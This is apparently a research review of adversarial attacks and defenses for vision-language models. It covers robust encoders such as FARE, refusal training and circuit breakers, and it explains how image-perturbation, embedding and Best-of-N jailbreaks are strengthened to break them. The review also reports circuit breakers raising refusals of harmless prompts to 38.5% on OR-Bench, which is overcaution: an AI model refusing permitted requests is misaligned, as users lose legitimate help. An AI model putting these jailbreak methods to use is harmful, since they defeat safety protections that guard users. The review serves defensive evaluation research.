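A successful attack proves a weakness no matter who runs it, so there is no reason to doubt the successful attacks that the developers of VLGuard and ADPO report. Developers' tests are also good at exposing weak training methods. Under the per-request attack, ordinary DPO and ADPO differ by 32.5 percentage points on LLaVA-1.5, which is too large a gap to be due to chance with 200 requests.

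Even a comparison like that assumes that the attack optimizes equally well against both models. PGD needs useful gradients, and training can make them less useful without removing the inputs that produce harmful answers. The attack then fails to find those inputs, and the model looks more robust than it is. Developers can check for this themselves by reporting whether the attack made the harmful answer more probable at all, and whether the success rate keeps rising when they add steps or restart from other images. If it was still rising when they stopped, the published figure is only a lower bound on the attack's success rate.

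If an attack on an image classifier fails even with no limit on the perturbation, the attack must be broken, because the attacker could simply replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. This check doesn't carry over to jailbreaks, where the harmful request is often in the text and a model could in principle refuse it whatever the image shows. So the 0% attack success rate that Yin and colleagues measured on LLaVA-1.5-13B with no limit on the perturbation doesn't show whether the attack was working properly.

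Developers' incentives are another reason for doubt. Developers who break their own defense go back and improve it. Once their attack fails, they have a result to publish and little reason to strengthen the attack. This doesn't require bad faith, and it affects the baselines too, since nobody gains from tuning a competitor's defense. A 0% attack success rate in a developer's own test is best read as meaning that the known attacks, with their usual settings, did not work. Outsiders can test the defense further where they have the materials, and Weng and colleagues have posted a code repository for ADPO.

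## Stronger attacks on adversarially trained vision encoders

TeCoA, FARE and Sim-CLIP retrain the vision encoder so that a perturbed image produces nearly the same vectors as the clean one, whereas refusal training changes how a model responds to a request. Their training involves no harmful requests, and the main test is whether the VLM still describes an image correctly under attack. For perturbations of up to 4/255, the range FARE's developers used, a later study measured scores similar to theirs. At 8/255, a thorough attack removes about 85% of the captioning score.

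### How TeCoA, FARE and Sim-CLIP train an encoder

CLIP classifies a photograph by choosing the candidate label whose text vector has the smallest angle to the photograph's image vector. TeCoA adversarially trains this classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs.

*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) identifies two problems with using a TeCoA-trained encoder in a VLM. TeCoA trains only on ImageNet's labels, so it can distort the vectors of images that don't fit any of them. Its loss also depends only on the angles between image and text vectors. If training doubled the length of an image's vector, the angles and the classification would stay the same, but LLaVA's projection layer would receive numbers twice as large as those it learned to process.

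Schlarmann and colleagues designed FARE to avoid both problems by training towards the original CLIP's vectors instead of labels. The loss for an image x is

$$L_{FARE}(\phi, x) = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left\| \phi(z) - \phi_{org}(x) \right\|_2^2$$

Here φ is the encoder being trained, φ_org is a frozen copy of the original, and z is any image within ε of x. The loss is the largest squared distance between the new encoder's vector for a perturbed image z and the original encoder's vector for the clean image x.

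The unperturbed image is also within the budget, so z can equal x. A small loss therefore means that the new encoder agrees with the original on both clean and attacked images, which is why a developer can swap it into LLaVA without retraining the rest of the model. If the loss for some image is r², the new encoder's vectors for the clean image and for every permitted perturbation lie within a distance r of the original vector, so no permitted attack can move the output by more than 2r. The bound isn't guaranteed, though, because FARE estimates the maximum with ten steps of PGD.

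The training takes two passes through ImageNet and about 0.2% of the computation used to train the original CLIP. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) write in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* that Sim-CLIP also keeps its vectors close to CLIP's. They describe a fourth method, AdPO, as preference optimization that teaches the encoder to favor correct outputs on clean images and reject adversarial ones. AdPO is unrelated to ADPO, which trains refusals.

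### The original claims

Schlarmann and colleagues trained TeCoA and FARE encoders at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, replaced the CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5-7B with each one, and ran white-box attacks on the resulting models. COCO is a captioning dataset scored with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches human-written captions and can exceed 100. VQAv2 is a set of questions about images, scored by percent accuracy.

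| Encoder in LLaVA | COCO clean | COCO 2/255 | COCO 4/255 | VQAv2 clean | VQAv2 2/255 | VQAv2 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 | 66.9 | 33.8 | 21.8 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 34.9 | 23.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 41.0 | 31.7 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 40.7 | 30.5 |

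FARE's advantage over TeCoA is largest on clean images. Under attack, it leads to better captions, but on VQAv2 the versions trained at 4/255 are about equal. Even the best encoder loses 60% of its COCO score under attack at 4/255.

Schlarmann and colleagues made their boldest claim about targeted attacks, in which a third party plants an image that makes the model output a sentence of the attacker's choosing. Their abstract concludes that such attacks "are no longer possible" with the new encoder. They tried six target sentences on 25 images each, with 10,000 steps of APGD per attempt because 500 steps gave a much weaker attack. All 150 attempts succeeded against the original CLIP at both budgets, and none succeeded against TeCoA or FARE trained at 4/255. Against the versions trained at 2/255, an attacker using 4/255 succeeded in 5 of the 150 attempts on TeCoA and 3 on FARE.

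An attempt counted as a success only if the output contained the exact target sentence. An image that made the model give a false description in different wording therefore counted as a failed targeted attack, even though it lowered the scores in the table above.

### FARE and Sim-CLIP at 8/255

Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (*Robust-LLaVA*, 2025) and Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) tested FARE and Sim-CLIP, both trained against perturbations of up to 4/255, with perturbations of up to 8/255. The two papers share three authors and some results. Their Sim-CLIP scores under the strongest attack match to the second decimal, so the papers contain one measurement of Sim-CLIP rather than two.

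Both papers use what they call an APGD ensemble, a sequence of attacks in which each step targets only the images whose scores are still above a threshold. The first step runs APGD for 100 iterations at half precision, using several human captions or answers as the outputs to move the model away from. The sequence then attacks the remaining images at single precision, which takes more computation but gives more accurate gradients. The 2026 paper also reports a weaker attack, a single run of APGD against one reference caption. This may move the model from that caption to another that the scoring also accepts.

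The ensemble's budget is new, but Schlarmann and colleagues, who developed FARE, had used nearly the same sequence in 2024. The ensemble is therefore a stronger attack than a single APGD run, but not stronger than the one they ran.

| FARE in LLaVA, ensemble attack | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, 2024 test | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | – |
| COCO, 2025 test | 117.3 | 54.5 | 35.1 | 18.0 |
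| VQAv2, 2024 test | 68.3 | 40.7 | 30.5 | – |
| VQAv2, 2025 test | 66.6 | 38.9 | 28.9 | 22.0 |

Scores under attack at the original budgets are slightly lower in the 2025 test, by at most six points. This close agreement is good evidence for the 2024 figures, because the 2025 team was promoting a competing approach and had no reason to overstate FARE's robustness. It also suggests that they tested FARE fairly, which makes their 8/255 figures more credible. The clean COCO score is higher in their test, probably because they trained LLaVA around each encoder instead of swapping the encoder into a finished model.

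The 2026 study shows how much the attack's strength matters at a fixed budget. The table gives the average CIDEr score over two captioning datasets and the average accuracy (in percent) over four question-answering datasets, with 500 images from each dataset.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions clean | APGD 4/255 | APGD 8/255 | Ensemble 8/255 | Questions clean | APGD 4/255 | APGD 8/255 | Ensemble 8/255 |
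|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 9.6 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 14.0 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 55.0 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 30.9 | 25.9 | 14.2 |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 49.4 | 30.3 | 11.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 21.8 | 13.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 54.3 | 36.6 | 20.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 26.1 | 19.1 | 10.1 |
| AdvXL-H | 82.9 | 70.7 | 54.7 | 32.9 | 44.6 | 35.3 | 25.8 | 21.3 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 81.5 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 43.0 | 32.5 | 25.9 |

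At 8/255, FARE keeps 45% of its clean captioning score under a single APGD run and 15% under the ensemble. On question answering, it keeps 53% and 29%. A weak attack can also hide differences between defenses. On question answering at 8/255, FARE and AdvXL-H are tied under the single run, but AdvXL-H leads by seven points under the ensemble. Malik and colleagues also tested AdPO against the ensemble. It did better than FARE with and without an attack, but they judged it similarly limited.

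Targeted attacks at 8/255 also weaken the claim that planted images no longer work. In the 2025 test, Malik and colleagues tried three target sentences on 25 images each. No attack on FARE succeeded at 4/255, but 12% did at 8/255, compared with 2.7% for Sim-CLIP. FARE's captions on the attacked images also got worse, with their CIDEr score falling from 84.1 to 53.9. The 2026 paper states that targeted attacks on encoders such as FARE become "largely successful" at 8/255, which does not match the 12% rate. The 2026 team had retrained FARE at a higher image resolution, which may explain the difference.

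The numerical claims for 2/255 and 4/255, including complete resistance to targeted attacks at 4/255, therefore hold with small corrections. The general conclusion that planted images no longer work does not hold beyond the tested budgets. Schlarmann and colleagues thought an attentive user could already notice changes of 4/255, but people don't inspect every image they give to an assistant, so an attacker may well accept a somewhat more visible change. Beyond the training budget, FARE still protects better than the original CLIP, but it loses most of its accuracy.

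### Encoders trained without a tie to CLIP

The best encoders in the table are from the AdvXL family, whose developers trained them adversarially on a web-scale collection of captioned images, not only on ImageNet. AdvXL-H then received further adversarial training on ImageNet, while AdvXLCLIP-L did not. The AdvXL encoders' vectors don't have to match CLIP's, so the encoders can't just replace CLIP in a finished VLM. Malik and colleagues therefore retrained LLaVA's projection and language model to work with them.

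Their main result is an average gain of 28 CIDEr points on captioning and 11.7 percentage points on question answering over encoders held close to CLIP. These figures match the difference between AdvXLCLIP-L and FARE under the ensemble attack at 8/255. The gain is similar under a single APGD run at 4/255, where the same two encoders differ by 26.5 CIDEr points and 12.1 percentage points. AdvXLCLIP-L also does better on clean images, and it is the same size as the CLIP encoder that LLaVA normally uses, so a larger network can't explain the result.

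Malik and colleagues' comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tie to CLIP, which they blame for FARE's limited robustness. FARE was trained for two passes through ImageNet, while AdvXLCLIP-L was adversarially trained on a far larger collection that included text, so the encoders also differ in the amount of training and the kind of data. The ViT-B/16 encoder in the table, adversarially trained on ImageNet alone, had no tie to CLIP either and did worse than FARE in every column, so removing the tie is not enough. Training with a FARE-style loss at AdvXL's scale would show whether the tie matters at all.

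The 2026 study offers a quick test for choosing an encoder before training a VLM around it. It trains a linear map from the robust encoder's space to CLIP's, so that the mapped vectors point in the same direction as CLIP's vectors for the same images. It then uses PGD at 1/255 to attack the encoder and map together as a classifier. The AdvXL encoders kept much of their robustness in this test, but the encoders trained only on ImageNet did not. The order was the same in the full LLaVA experiments.

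The 2025 study also tested whether a VLM could be both robust and accurate if it had one encoder of each kind. It used AdvXL-G, a larger relative of AdvXL-H, as the robust encoder. On COCO, adding the original CLIP raised the clean score from 110.4 to 125.9. Under a single APGD run at 4/255, however, the score fell from 93.2 to 18.1, since the attacker can attack the model through the less robust encoder. Adding FARE instead of CLIP gave 64.8 under the same attack, close to the 61.1 that FARE reached alone.

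The larger encoders have their own weaknesses. On TextVQA, which asks about writing in pictures, AdvXL-H answers 21% of questions correctly on unaltered images, compared with 43% for CLIP and 39% for AdvXLCLIP-L. All the robust encoders also perform poorly at low contrast. Between the mildest and the most severe loss of contrast, the COCO score falls by 31% with CLIP, 94% with FARE and 95% with AdvXLCLIP-L. An attacker who only wants the model to fail, and who can ignore the limit on pixel changes, may be able to lower the contrast instead of using gradients.

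### Adversarial training of the whole model

Malik and colleagues also adversarially trained LLaVA's projection and language model during instruction tuning, the second stage of LLaVA's training. They perturbed images with three steps of PGD at 4/255 to make the correct answer less likely, then updated both components on the perturbed images.

With the original CLIP, this lowered the average caption score on clean images from 100.3 to 54.8 and accuracy on questions from 54.6% to 36.6%. Under a single APGD run at 8/255, the caption score fell from 5.1 to 1.8 and accuracy on questions from 12.5% to 5.9%. Under the ensemble, both were close to zero before and after.

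Malik and colleagues attribute this to the fragility of CLIP's features. The CLIP encoder stayed frozen in these runs, which suggests a more specific reason. If a perturbation can make the vectors of a train look like those of a pizza, the language model can't reliably recover the train. Training it to say "train" anyway teaches it to disregard the image, which hurts performance on clean images too. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can't compensate for a fragile encoder, but it doesn't test whether training CLIP along with the rest would have worked. ADPO's adversarial refusal training is an easier task in this respect, since the same refusal can be correct for every image.

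With AdvXLCLIP-L, the method helped a little. Under the ensemble at 8/255, caption scores rose by 1.9 CIDEr points, from 41.6 to 43.5, and question-answering accuracy rose by 4.3 percentage points, from 25.9% to 30.2%. On clean images, they fell by 4.0 CIDEr points and 2.4 percentage points. If a point lost on clean images matters as much as a point gained on attacked ones, the training is a net benefit for captions only when more than two thirds of all images carry the strongest attack. For questions, the threshold is a little over one third. Developers who fear rare but damaging attacks will give more weight to the gains on attacked images.

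The gain also varies with the attack. At 4/255, the budget used in training, neither average improved under a single APGD run. Under the ensemble, the gain on COCO was 3.9 points at 2/255, 4.0 at 4/255 and 3.1 at 8/255. It's unusual for a defense to look better under a stronger attack, and this is evidence against the suspicion that the training merely made the gradients less useful. The model's scores under two attacks with a different objective, C&W and a variant of it, were also similar to those under APGD.

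Updating the encoder during this stage reduced the ensemble score for captions from 43.5 to 35.1. Training with three PGD steps on a modest dataset apparently removed some of the robustness that the encoder had gained from its much longer earlier training.

### TeCoA and FARE in retrieval models

Another experiment seems to suggest that TeCoA and FARE can be worse than no defense. Tian, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, used both as baselines for their own defense on three models, ALBEF, TCL and BLIP. The tests measured retrieval, which means finding the picture that belongs to a caption, or the reverse. Unlike CLIP, these models pass words and image regions through a shared network before scoring the match.

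The attacker has the weights, perturbs the image by up to 2/255 or 4/255, and tries to make it match the wrong text. Tian and colleagues' defense, function-word de-attention (FDA), reduces the influence of words such as "the" and "of" on how the model processes the image. They therefore added an adaptive attack, masked APGD, that hides those words when computing the perturbation so that it doesn't rely on them. These are masked APGD's success rates (%) at 4/255 for text-to-image retrieval on the Flickr30k dataset.

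| Model | Undefended | TeCoA | FARE | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 80.9 | 85.5 | 86.3 | 75.8 |
| TCL | 81.6 | 80.1 | 79.6 | 86.2 |
| BLIP | 71.3 | 75.7 | 80.5 | 60.6 |

TeCoA and FARE are slightly worse than no defense on ALBEF and BLIP and slightly better on TCL. Across both retrieval directions and a further test of ALBEF on COCO, each defense was worse than none in six of eight comparisons at 4/255. At 2/255, TeCoA was worse in three of the eight and FARE in five. Masked APGD isn't always the strongest attack. Ordinary APGD succeeds against undefended BLIP 86.4% of the time, and more often when BLIP is defended with TeCoA or FARE.

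These results are weak evidence about the published encoders, because Tian and colleagues trained their own versions. To keep clean accuracy close to that of FDA, they lowered the training budget to 1, apparently meaning 1/255, and trained for one to four passes through the data. The attack at 4/255 was thus four times as large as any used in training. The results support the narrower claim that light adversarial training may give no protection against attacks well beyond its budget. In a second task, finding the object that a phrase describes, TeCoA reduced attack success by about a fifth and FARE by about an eighth, but at most 12% of those attacks had succeeded against the undefended model.

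In FDA's own tests on BLIP at 4/255, ordinary APGD succeeded against the defense in 28.4% of cases, while masked APGD, an adaptive attack that masks the words, succeeded in 60.6%. Against undefended BLIP, masking the words made the attack weaker.

### Why a robust encoder doesn't make a model refuse

Captioning tests measure whether the model reports what is in the image, whereas jailbreak tests measure whether it declines a harmful request, which the language model decides. With a perfect FARE encoder, the model would respond to an attacked image just as it responds to the clean one, so it would still comply with any harmful request that it complies with when the image is clean.

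Schlarmann and colleagues tested this by running Qi and colleagues' attack with 40 harmful requests. The table shows how many requests produced harmful answers. TeCoA and FARE were trained at 4/255.

| Budget | Original CLIP | TeCoA | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| 16/255 | 24 | 14 | 15 |
| 32/255 | 28 | 14 | 16 |
| 64/255 | 36 | 23 | 23 |

The robust encoders make no difference to safety when images are unperturbed. With perturbations up to 32/255, eight times the maximum used in training, they keep the number of harmful answers near the unperturbed level, but at 64/255 they no longer do. Schlarmann and colleagues call the test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness because they used only one attack.

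Protection against the jailbreak lasted surprisingly far beyond the training budget, given that FARE's captions collapse at 8/255. One likely reason is that the jailbreak uses a single image for all requests, while the captioning attacks compute a new perturbation for each image. An attack that optimized a new image for each request might succeed at smaller budgets.

The later white-box tests used the same attack with about 1,200 prompts meant to elicit toxic text, and a classifier counted the toxic answers. The 2026 paper gives these totals. "Whole-model training" means AdvXLCLIP-L after adversarial instruction tuning.

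| Budget | Original CLIP | FARE | Sim-CLIP | AdvXLCLIP-L | AdvXLCLIP-L, whole-model training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 573 | 274 | 238 | 217 | 196 |
| 64/255 | 503 | 299 | 422 | 272 | 252 |
| 128/255 | 541 | 626 | 454 | 271 | 261 |

Malik and colleagues conclude that their models reduce toxic output at every attack strength. The totals are consistent with this, but part of the table conflicts with the 2025 paper, which gives the same totals of 503, 299, 422 and 272 for a budget of 128/255 and attributes the last to AdvXL-H, not AdvXLCLIP-L. At least one of the papers must have mislabeled the data. The mistake determines whether FARE appears to help or harm at 128/255, where it either cuts toxic answers from 503 to 299 or raises them from 541 to 626, depending on which paper is right.

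The table also shows that the attack didn't find the best available images. The total for the original CLIP drops from 573 at 16/255 to 503 at 64/255, even though any image permitted at the smaller budget is also permitted at the larger one. The totals are therefore lower bounds on what a perfect search would achieve, and a difference between two encoders may partly reflect luck in the search. The 2026 table has no row for unperturbed images, so it doesn't show how many of the 196 toxic answers in the best case would have appeared without an attack.

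The 2025 paper adds a black-box test with HADES, an attack that puts part of the harmful request into the picture as text and attaches a harmful generated image. HADES doesn't depend on small pixel changes, so the encoders' training doesn't address it directly. All of the models remain unsafe against HADES, whose average success rate over 600 harmful instructions was 62.4% with the original CLIP, 55.9% with FARE, 55.8% with Sim-CLIP, 48.1% with AdvXL-G and 45.4% with AdvXL-H.

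Part of the improvement may come from a reduced ability to read text in images, because a model can't follow instructions it can't read. In the 2025 tests, accuracy on clean TextVQA questions was 44% with the original CLIP and 25% with AdvXL-H. But accuracy was also 25% with Sim-CLIP, and HADES succeeded against it ten percentage points more often than against AdvXL-H, so reading ability can't be the whole explanation.

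## A case study of one defense re-tested by others: circuit breakers

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) proposed changing the language model's internal computation so that a model that starts on a harmful answer can't finish it. Robust encoders, by contrast, act before the language model, and refusal training acts on its answer. Gray Swan AI, the company behind the method, released code and models, and several outside teams attacked the text-only models, reaching success rates between 52% and 100%. The vision-language version has had no comparable test. The closest is a set of experiments on Chameleon, a different kind of multimodal model, where the defense appeared to hold up well.

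### How circuit breaking works

Each layer of a language model computes a vector for every token, and Zou and colleagues call these vectors the model's representations. They argue that refusal training teaches a model to turn down a request at the start, but leaves intact the representations it would use to write the harmful answer, so an attack that gets past the refusal can still reach them. Attacks vary, but each has to end in a harmful answer, so a defense that disrupts the representations behind such answers should also work against attacks it wasn't designed for.

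The training uses a "circuit breaker set" of harmful text and a "retain set" of ordinary conversations. For a harmful example x_s, the rerouting loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{r_{cb}(x_s)\cdot r_{orig}(x_s)}{\|r_{cb}(x_s)\|_2\;\|r_{orig}(x_s)\|_2}\right)$$

Here r_orig is the representation in a frozen copy of the original model, and r_cb is the representation in the model being trained. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. ReLU turns negative values into 0, so the loss stops pushing the vectors apart once they are at right angles. If the original vector is (3, 4), a new vector of (6, 8) gives a loss of 1 because only the length has changed, while (4, -3) gives a loss of 0.

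For an ordinary example x_r, the retain loss is the distance between the two models' representations:

$$\mathcal{L}_r = \left\| r_{orig}(x_r) - r_{cb}(x_r) \right\|_2$$

It does the same job as FARE's tie to the original CLIP, since the rest of the network keeps receiving the vectors it expects. At step t of T, the total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right)\mathcal{L}_s + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_r$$

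where α is a constant. The training begins with all the weight on rerouting and ends with equal weight on both losses. For the text models it takes 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one GPU.

Neither loss specifies what the model should say in place of the harmful answer. In practice, the model often begins to comply and then breaks off into meaningless text. In models that already refuse well, a harmful request would mostly produce the representations of a refusal, so Zou and colleagues delete the request and train on the harmful answer alone.

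Unlike adversarial training, the method has no inner maximization. The harmful examples are fixed in advance, as in refusal fine-tuning. The claim that the defense works against any attack assumes that every input leading to a harmful answer produces representations similar to those in the training examples. An attacker with the weights can search for inputs that violate this assumption.

One of the developers' experiments suggests that similarity to the training examples matters. They sorted the harmful data into six categories and trained a separate model on each. Attacks succeeded 0% to 8.2% of the time on requests from the category used in training, but up to 80.1% of the time on requests from another category. The experiment varied the topic and not the attack, so it doesn't refute the assumption, but it shows that the rerouting doesn't cover harmful output in general.

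### The claim for LLaVA-NeXT

Zou and colleagues applied the method to LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, a successor to LLaVA-1.5 built on a Mistral language model. They froze the vision encoder and the projection layer and trained small add-on matrices in three layers of the language model. To make the multimodal part of the harmful data, they used a VLM to describe ordinary photographs and an uncensored language model to write harmful requests and answers to go with the descriptions.

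The researchers then used PGD, with white-box access to the model, a perturbation budget of 32/255 and 1,000 steps, to search for an image that made the model begin its answer by agreeing. They tested 133 harmful requests with images, 54 from HarmBench and 79 from MM-SafetyBench, and judged by hand whether the model complied. They compared the defended model with the original model and with the original model plus a prompt telling it to refuse unsafe questions. MMMU tests multimodal knowledge and reasoning, and LLaVA-Wild tests conversation about images.

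| | Original | With safety prompt | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance without attack (%) | 77.4 | 12.0 | 2.3 |
| Compliance under PGD (%) | 91.0 | 96.2 | 14.3 |
| MMMU score | 34.7 | 33.8 | 34.2 |
| LLaVA-Wild score | 79.2 | 75.9 | 79.3 |

Under attack, circuit breakers reduced the number of successful requests from 121 of 133 to 19, and neither capability score changed by more than half a point. The safety prompt did nearly as well against images that had not been optimized but was useless against optimized ones.

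Zou and colleagues conclude in their abstract that circuit breakers let a multimodal system "reliably withstand" images that aim to produce harmful content. That is generous, since the optimized images raised the number of requests the defended model complied with from 3 to 19. On requests involving fraud or physical harm, compliance rose from zero to about 18%. The claim also covers only harmful content. Zou and colleagues say the method wouldn't stop attacks that make a model mislabel a picture, which are the kind that FARE and similar encoders address.

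A more serious doubt concerns the attack's objective. PGD optimized the image to make the model begin its answer with agreement, but circuit breakers are supposed to act after the answer has begun. An image can therefore fully meet this objective and still yield gibberish. The hand labeling keeps such answers from counting as successes, so the 14.3% is probably an accurate result for this attack. But an attacker who knew about the defense would choose an objective that also covers the rest of the answer.

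Neither capability benchmark tests whether the model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous. Zou and colleagues measured refusals for the text version of Llama-3 on ordinary, non-toxic requests from WildChat, a collection of real chats. Circuit breakers raised the refusal rate from 2.2% to 6.2%, still well below Claude 3 Opus's 20.6%. The research group Confirm Labs found a much larger increase in *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a check posted days after the models came out. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts written to provoke mistaken refusals, the rate rose from 4% to 38.5%.

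Both measurements can be right, since most real chats contain nothing that sounds dangerous. In the discussion of *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a co-author argued that OR-Bench is the better test because it concentrates on borderline cases, and that making a model "more jumpy" is the easiest way to block more attacks. The LLaVA-NeXT version could also be blocking more attacks because it is jumpier, and the published scores wouldn't show this.

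### Outside attacks on the text models

Zou and colleagues had also tested their text models against an input embedding attack, which they considered unrealistically strong. This attack adds vectors to the prompt and adjusts them by gradient descent, and the vectors don't have to correspond to any token in the vocabulary. It succeeded in 92.1% of cases against the original Mistral model and 15.7% against the version with circuit breakers. For Llama-3, the figures were 80.4% and 9.6%.

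Schwinn and Geisler suspected that the attack was flawed, because it could change its vectors without limit and still usually failed. They acknowledged that this warning sign from other domains might not apply to jailbreaks, but thought the claimed robustness was probably too high. They made three simple changes to the attack, one of them to the optimizer, and did no further tuning. The success rate against the circuit-breaker models rose to 100%.

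Since only the attack had changed, the original 9.6% and 15.7% reflected a poor search and were weak evidence of the models' robustness. The original attack had seemed sound because it worked on the undefended models, which is a weak check. The tests of SafeMLLM relied on the same check.

This attack has little relevance outside a laboratory for a text-only chatbot, because users type words and can't submit vectors. Someone who has the weights can submit vectors, but can also retrain the model to remove the defense. The attack is more relevant to a VLM, because ordinary users can submit images, whose vectors don't have to match any word. Users have only partial control over these vectors, which have to come out of the vision encoder and the projection layer. The result therefore shows that the language model isn't a barrier by itself, but leaves open whether any actual image can produce the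 vectors required.

Text-only attacks have also succeeded. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent the Llama-3 circuit-breaker model up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each request, with no access to its weights. After checking flagged answers by hand, they found at least one harmful answer for 52% of 159 HarmBench requests. The attack succeeded on 94% of requests against an undefended Llama 3.1 model, so the defense made the attack harder.

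These figures aren't comparable with the single-digit rates in the original paper, because a request counts as broken if any one of thousands of attempts works. Across the models Hughes and colleagues tested, resending a successful prompt produced a harmful answer only about a fifth of the time, though an attacker who keeps trying needs only one. They also reached a 67% success rate against Cygnet, a commercial model that combines circuit breakers with other defenses and for which Zou and colleagues had reported 0% under almost every attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) later reached 100% against text circuit breakers with an attack trained by reinforcement learning.

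Confirm Labs found a weakness related to the doubt about PGD's objective. Attacks that optimize a prompt usually try to make the model begin its response with a particular phrase, and Confirm Labs broke the Llama-3 model by choosing a different one. A commenter objected that Confirm Labs had chosen and tested the phrase on the same single request. The objection is fair regarding success rates, since one case can't show how much extra work the defense creates for an attacker. Still, this phrase was only the fourth they tried, which suggests that the weakness wasn't hard to find.

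### The Chameleon experiments

Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, tested circuit breakers against optimized images on Chameleon-7B rather than LLaVA. Chameleon-7B converts each image into 1,024 tokens from a fixed vocabulary and processes them like words. It has no separate projection layer that feeds image vectors to an already trained language model.

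This design hinders gradient attacks. An encoder first computes 1,024 vectors, and the model then replaces each with a token from its list. A tiny change in a pixel usually leaves the choice of token unchanged and occasionally flips it, so there is no useful gradient. Rando and colleagues got around this by training a small network, which they call a tokenizer shortcut, to approximate the conversion smoothly. Their one-hot shortcut outputs a weighted mixture of existing tokens, while their embedding shortcut outputs vectors directly and isn't restricted to such mixtures.

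The researchers trained the circuit breakers on text alone, then computed new images to attack the defended model, with no limit on how much the pixels could change. They tested the attacks on 80 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark. For the universal attacks, they optimized one image on 20 other requests. The table includes the text attack GCG for comparison.

| Success rate (%) | Default model | With circuit breakers |
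|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Universal image, one-hot shortcut | 51.3 | 1.3 |
| Universal image, embedding shortcut | 72.5 | 10.0 |
| Image per request, one-hot shortcut | 71.3 | 0.0 |
| Image per request, embedding shortcut | 70.0 | 3.8 |
| Universal text (GCG) | 46.3 | 1.3 |
| Text per request (GCG) | 63.8 | 10.0 |

Rando and colleagues conclude that circuit breakers trained only on text can protect against images. The result most favorable to the defense is for the universal one-hot image, which succeeds on 41 of 80 requests without circuit breakers and on only one with them, no more than the defended model answers without any attack. But the embedding shortcut still succeeds on 8 of the 80 requests. The researchers explain that this attack has more freedom to get around the defense, which fits what Schwinn and Geisler found when they optimized vectors directly.

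In the tests on the default model, images made with the embedding shortcut had a 70.0% success rate while the shortcut replaced the real conversion, but this dropped to zero when Chameleon converted them normally. For one-hot images, the rate dropped from 71.3% to 47.5%. The 10.0% figure therefore applies to someone who can replace part of the model, not to a user who uploads a picture. The one-hot figures are more relevant to that user, although they come from the weaker attack.

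The table contains good evidence that the search missed successful images. An attacker who can choose a new image for each request could use the universal image every time, so the best per-request attack must succeed at least as often as the universal one. But with the embedding shortcut and circuit breakers, the per-request attack succeeded on only 3 requests, while the universal image succeeded on 8. The per-request search therefore missed suitable images for at least 5 requests. Randomness in the model's answers could account for some of the difference, but the one-hot images show the same pattern, with no successes for the per-request attack and one for the universal image.

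The attack's success can also vary drastically with its settings, as Rando and colleagues warn. On the default model, changing one smoothing setting in the one-hot shortcut moved the success rate between 12.9% and 71.3%, and a less specific target phrase lowered it to 13.8%. They report no separate search for the best settings against the defended model, and those settings may differ.

Even so, a weak optimizer can't be the whole explanation. The defended model refused 81.3% of requests without an attack and 53.8% with the universal embedding image, yet only 10.0% of its answers to the attacked requests counted as harmful. The image evidently prevented many refusals without producing harmful answers, which is how circuit breakers are supposed to work. The one-hot image had a similar effect, with refusals at 58.8% and harmful answers at 1.3%.

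Part of this gap may come from the scoring. Circuit breakers often make Chameleon produce gibberish, which the automatic judges sometimes wrongly scored as a jailbreak. Rando and colleagues therefore discounted any answer with more than 15 special characters, not counting common punctuation, but only for the defended model. The rule is reasonable, but it could also have discounted harmful answers that contained computer code or heavy formatting. Reading the discounted answers would show how often it did.

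The low attack success rates on Chameleon show that text-only training can disrupt harmful answers prompted by an image, at least under the attacks tried. They are best taken as lower bounds, because the per-request results give a specific reason to think a better search would succeed more often.

### Where the LLaVA-NeXT claim stands

Literature searches in October 2026 found no outside attack that re-optimized images against the circuit-breaker version of LLaVA-NeXT, so Zou and colleagues' multimodal claim remains untested by outsiders. Hughes and colleagues attacked several VLMs with images, but they left the Llama-3 models, including the one with circuit breakers, out of those experiments. Zou and colleagues repeat the multimodal claim and the original embedding-attack figures in the NeurIPS version of their paper.

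The 14.3% figure may understate what a determined attacker could do. The same developers' embedding attack missed most of the successes available to it, and their image attack likewise tries to elicit an agreeable opening. A malicious user could also ignore the 32/255 perturbation budget. On the other hand, images must pass through LLaVA-NeXT's frozen encoder, which may rule out many of the vectors that broke the text models. Results on Chameleon can't settle this, because its images reach the language model by a different route. Settling it would require testing new images computed against the defended LLaVA-NeXT, with an objective that extends past the opening words.

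## Experiments that changed the type of attack

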